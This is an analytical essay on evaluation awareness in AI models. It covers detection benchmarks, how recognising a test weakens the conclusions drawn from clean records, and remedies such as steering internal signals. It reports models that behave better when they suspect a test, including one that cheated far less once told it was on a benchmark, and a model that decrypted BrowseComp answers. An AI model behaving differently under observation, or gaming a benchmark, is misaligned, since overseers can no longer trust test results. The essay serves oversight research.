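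Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, repeated the measurement on 12 models, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Because a question that worked well for one model could work badly for another, they chose up to five for each model from a list of 20. One question was whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone in the real world. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies scored higher than its predecessors. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored highest, is now several releases old, so current models may well do better.

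The scores depend partly on which model's writing the transcripts contain, since all the models judged conversations involving Claude Opus 4.5 to be more like real use than conversations involving other models. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the models answered honestly. They treat the scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, because a model that can spot a test when asked may otherwise never consider whether it is being tested.

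A score of 0.89 could weaken a clean record slightly or drastically, depending on how much a conversation must look like a test before the model changes its behaviour. Suppose the model rates each conversation on this, and its ratings for tests and for real use follow two bell curves of equal width. If it behaves especially well only above a rating that 10% of real conversations reach, it will do so in about two thirds of tests, and the limit from 3,000 clean tests rises from 0.1% to only 0.28%. If it instead misbehaves only in the 10% of real conversations that look least like tests, only about one test in 780 will look that real, and the limit rises to nearly 8%.

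Companies also count how often a model mentions a possible test in its answers or written reasoning. Li and colleagues report that Anthropic saw this rate rise from 20% to 80% while training Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model that Anthropic released in November 2026, mentioned possible tests more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

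These rates depend heavily on the test. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the exchange as a test in fewer than 5% of cases under every condition. Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic reported significant rates of evaluation awareness in the earlier Mythos 5 and said the model didn't always say so when it recognised a test.

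Heidari and colleagues compared six open models' answers with their internal activity. They told each model in one prompt that it was talking to a real user and in another that it was talking to an AI evaluator, then averaged the difference in internal activity over 16 such pairs. At the best point inside each model, the resulting signal scored above 0.7 at separating real conversations from honesty-test questions. At least 93.9% of each model's answers to those questions showed no sign of awareness of being tested, and the signal barely predicted which answers did. Picking the best of many points makes the method look better than it is, and at some points the signal did worse than guessing.

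Some evaluators have decided that models' awareness of being tested made their results too unreliable to use. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding the full results of tests that tempted Claude Haiku 4.5 to commit blackmail or attempt murder. The model had often said that it was in a test, so the company doubted that it would behave the same way in a real emergency. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of another Anthropic model for a similar reason.

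### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model may recognise a test and say so without changing its behaviour, and only a change in behaviour undermines the test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) argues that researchers should distinguish between recognising a test, saying so and behaving differently.

Sometimes the change in behavior is obvious. BrowseComp is a benchmark that tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. A correct answer obtained this way doesn't show how well the model can search the web.

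The evidence on misbehaviour is less direct. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's audits of Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading internal signals reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored how strongly those signals linked awareness of a test to something the model did. The link was strong enough to count in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. If that 43% included every test Mythos 5.2 recognised, and it never misbehaved in those tests, the upper limit on its misbehaviour rate inferred from a clean record would rise by a factor of 1/0.57, or about 1.75.

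cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much awareness of being tested changed behaviour, or even in which direction. The judge linked a signal to a choice but did not see what the model would have chosen without the signal. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better because it expects a score, or it might behave worse because it expects no real consequences.

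An experiment can settle this by changing only how test-like the situation seems. In peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a blogger gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with one extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The results were:

| Model | Runs with cheating, without the line | With the line |
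|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

For Fable 5.2, a tester who ran only the labelled version would have found about a fifth as much cheating as in the unlabelled version. The blogger calls the result very tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work on one environment. The line might also have hinted that cheating would lose points, in which case it changed more than the model's belief about whether this was a test. The 34% cheating rate in the unlabelled runs may not match the rate in real use, because Fable 5.2 might have suspected a test in some of those runs.

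Researchers who change a model's awareness of being tested have got mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several of these experiments. Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem adjusted models' internal signals that they were being tested, and found that safety-related behaviour changed by an amount and in a direction that varied between models. Bronson Schoen and colleagues changed how often a model took covert actions by inserting or removing passages about tests in its reasoning. In a 2026 study, Knecht and colleagues made similar changes to the reasoning of open models and found at most small effects on the models' answers.

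*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also found that detecting a test and behaving differently in it were only weakly connected in open models, but it examined the change in behaviour in depth for only one model. The open models in these studies are also weaker than the best closed ones, and the two versions of Fable show that a small effect in one model does not guarantee a small effect in its successor.

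Sceptics suspect that researchers read too much into some of this behaviour. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on scheming by AI models with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers relied heavily on anecdotes and were too ready to see human traits in their animals. Summerfield and colleagues warned that people who study AI models risk making the same mistakes.

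Their criticism is a good reason to distrust striking transcripts. A model that writes "this looks like a test" may be repeating a phrase common in its training data, and the sentence may have no effect on what it does next. Knecht's results fit that explanation. The comparison of prompts with and without the extra line is harder to dismiss, because it counts behaviour under both conditions and doesn't require interpreting what the model wrote.

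The criticism also matters less for deciding whether to trust a test. Volkswagen's software had no intentions or understanding, but it still made the laboratory results a worthless guide to pollution on the road. A tester therefore needs to know whether a model's behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested, and she can study that without deciding whether the model is scheming.

### Getting round recognition

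One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. Reducing the share of recognised tests from 90% to 50% tightens the limit as much as running five times as many tests. But testers may not know how well they have succeeded. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, an article about Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, that the company is trying to make its tests more realistic but admits that its ways of measuring awareness are imperfect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) itself lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

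A realistic task may not be enough to keep a model from recognizing a test. Li and colleagues showed models transcripts from GDPval, a benchmark of realistic professional work. When judging whether a transcript came from a test, GPT-5.4 often relied on the task itself, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more often treated explicit signs of scoring as decisive. One model can therefore recognize a test that another mistakes for real use.

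Testers can also start from real conversations. Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed removing the last answer from a recorded conversation and having the new model write its own. The earlier answers still come from a different model, though. Li and colleagues regenerated up to the last nine messages of such conversations, and the original model's identity still affected how much they seemed like tests. The method is also harder to use for agents, because testers can't give an untested model the chance to delete a customer's real files, and a simulated computer may contain signs that it is simulated.

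Testers don't need to imitate real use perfectly if they can compare test results with records of real use. This is how the West Virginia engineers found the difference in Volkswagen's cars. Suppose a model fails in 1% of real conversations but recognises 90% of tests as tests and never fails in those. Testers who run 3,000 tests should expect about three failures, while a sample of 3,000 real conversations should contain about 30. They would easily notice the difference, provided they can recognise failures in conversations that nobody designed as tests.

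The comparison comes too late to prevent the first failures. Volkswagen's cars had been on sale for about six years when the violation notice arrived. Records of ordinary use also include few of the extreme situations that most worry safety researchers. If a model would help with a biological weapon once in ten million conversations, a sample of 3,000 will almost certainly miss it. Outside auditors may not be able to see the records, which contain customers' private conversations. A model that suspects somebody is monitoring its real conversations may behave well in them too, so the company would learn little about how it behaves when it believes nobody is watching.

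A simpler comparison is to give a model the same task with and without signs of a test, as peralice did. cheema wants Anthropic to report how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour, which would let readers correct the test results. A large difference between the two versions is strong evidence of a problem. But if the model behaves equally well in both, it may have recognised both as tests.

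Researchers with access to a model's internals can instead try to remove its recognition that it is being tested. As a positive control, Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints (labels for kinds of data) to its Python programs during tests but not in real use. The model also learned to treat any exchange with an invented evaluation company as a test. When they shifted its internal signals towards those of real use, it added type hints less often, even though the test stayed the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls evaluation awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument", and this method offers a way to investigate it.

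Hua and colleagues knew which behaviour to look for because they had trained it into the model. In an ordinary model, nobody knows beforehand whether awareness of tests changes its behaviour, or whether a single signal represents all of that awareness. Changing internal signals can also damage a model. When Heidari and colleagues changed them in Qwen3-32B, some of the stronger changes made the model return empty answers. A tester who counted only harmful answers would mistake this for perfect behaviour. If a milder change has no effect on behaviour, the model may be behaving consistently, or the researchers may have changed the wrong signal.
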